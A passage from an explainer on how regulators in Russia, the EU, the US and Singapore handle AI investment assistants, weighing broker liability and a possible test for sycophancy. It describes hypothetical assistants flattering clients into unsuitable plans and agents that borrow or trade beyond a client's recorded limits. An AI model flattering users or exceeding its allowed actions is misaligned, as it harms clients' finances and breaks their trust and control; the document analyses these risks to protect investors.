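This kind of checkpoint examines actions, so it can miss flattery that happens earlier. If an assistant persuades Anna that her plan is brilliant and she raises the limit on steel herself, the purchase falls within her instructions and the system may carry it out. The checkpoint's outcome for suspicious patterns could catch some of these cases, but only if the firm looks for clients who loosen their limits after talking to an agent.

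### Europe and the United States

In May 2024 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told investment firms that they remain responsible for advice and other services when they use AI, including programs from other companies. In March 2025 it warned retail investors that publicly available AI tools are not authorised or supervised as advisers and are not required to act in an investor's best interests. The warning is similar to Mamuta's advice, but it focuses more on accuracy and accountability than on flattery.

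In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a stricter rule, which it withdrew in June 2025. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. It could have covered a broker's assistant that praised clients to get them to trade more, but probably not an independent chatbot that flattered users without earning anything from their trades.

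In its annual oversight report that December, FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, warned that AI agents could act without human approval and go beyond what the user intended. The report added no new rules, but brokers have to follow FINRA's existing rules on supervision and records whether or not they use AI.

Russia, Singapore, the EU and the United States all hold supervised firms to their existing duties, and all have difficulty dealing with independent assistants that clients find on their own. Their guidance to firms differs more. MAS describes a control that could block a bad order, ESMA explains how existing duties apply to new tools, and the Bank of Russia has so far written in most detail about security.

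### Whether any rule covers flattery

None of these financial rules mentions flattery. The Bank's ethics code recommends measuring whether clients are satisfied with AI services. Satisfaction scores can miss flattery or even rise because of it, but the code also recommends that firms set their own quality indicators and check them regularly. A broker could use one of these to track how often its assistant approves unsuitable plans.

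The Bank of Russia came closer to the subject in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It asked the Board to pay attention to misselling, the sale of unsuitable products, whether intentional or unintentional. Flattery fits the unintentional kind. The Bank also proposed that firms include customer complaints specialists when they review their AI. Complaints would reveal some flattery, but probably only after clients had lost money, because few people complain when they are told they are right.

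The EU's AI Act prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This rule might cover extreme cases, such as an assistant designed to flatter people into ruinous trades. It would be much harder to apply to ordinary sycophancy, which arises as a side effect of training.

In December 2025, dozens of American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They were mainly concerned with harm to children and vulnerable users, and their letter is not a rule. But it shows that officials can ask developers about flattery without waiting for a financial regulator to define it.

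### How strict the duties should be

The economic case for stricter duties is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should have a reason to do so. Suppose a broker has 10,000 clients with agents, and each year 1% of them lose 30,000 roubles each, or 3 million in total, because an agent borrows money contrary to their instructions. If the broker could prevent this for 1 million a year, clients and broker combined would be 2 million better off. But if clients bear all the losses, the broker saves 1 million by doing nothing.

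Stricter duties on brokers would also help investors who cannot hold a foreign developer to account, because the broker is in Russia, holds the records and could lose its licence. Voluntary standards put a careful broker at a disadvantage if clients prefer an easier, more flattering service, although the evidence on how much flattery people want is mixed.

Automatic compensation would also give Anna a reason to choose a reckless agent. Suppose an agent breaks her limits and is equally likely to make or lose 40,000 roubles. If she could keep the gain but reclaim the loss, she would make 20,000 roubles on average at the broker's expense. A fair rule would require her to report the breach promptly, before she could know how the trade would turn out. It would also rely on limits recorded with the broker instead of her account of a conversation.

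Brokers might also respond to heavy liability by closing their connections to outside agents. Some clients would then let an agent control their browser, where the broker could not give it a restricted key or easily tell the agent's orders from the client's. Others would lose a service that might have kept them from making worse mistakes themselves. The Bank has reason to avoid both results, and light regulation lets it learn from small failures while few clients have given agents much power.

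A duty not to flatter would be especially hard to write. An inspector can check whether a broker allowed forbidden borrowing, but may struggle to decide whether "this is a sensible plan" was flattery or a fair opinion. Firms afraid of a fine could also attach a warning to everything, and clients would soon stop reading them.

The Bank could therefore require brokers to enforce a client's recorded limits, keep logs and compensate clients when those controls fail. It could be less strict about flattery, asking brokers that offer their own assistants to test how often the assistants judge an unsuitable plan differently depending on whose idea it is, and to publish the results. The Bank would still have no authority over general chatbots, but it could run the same test on them itself.
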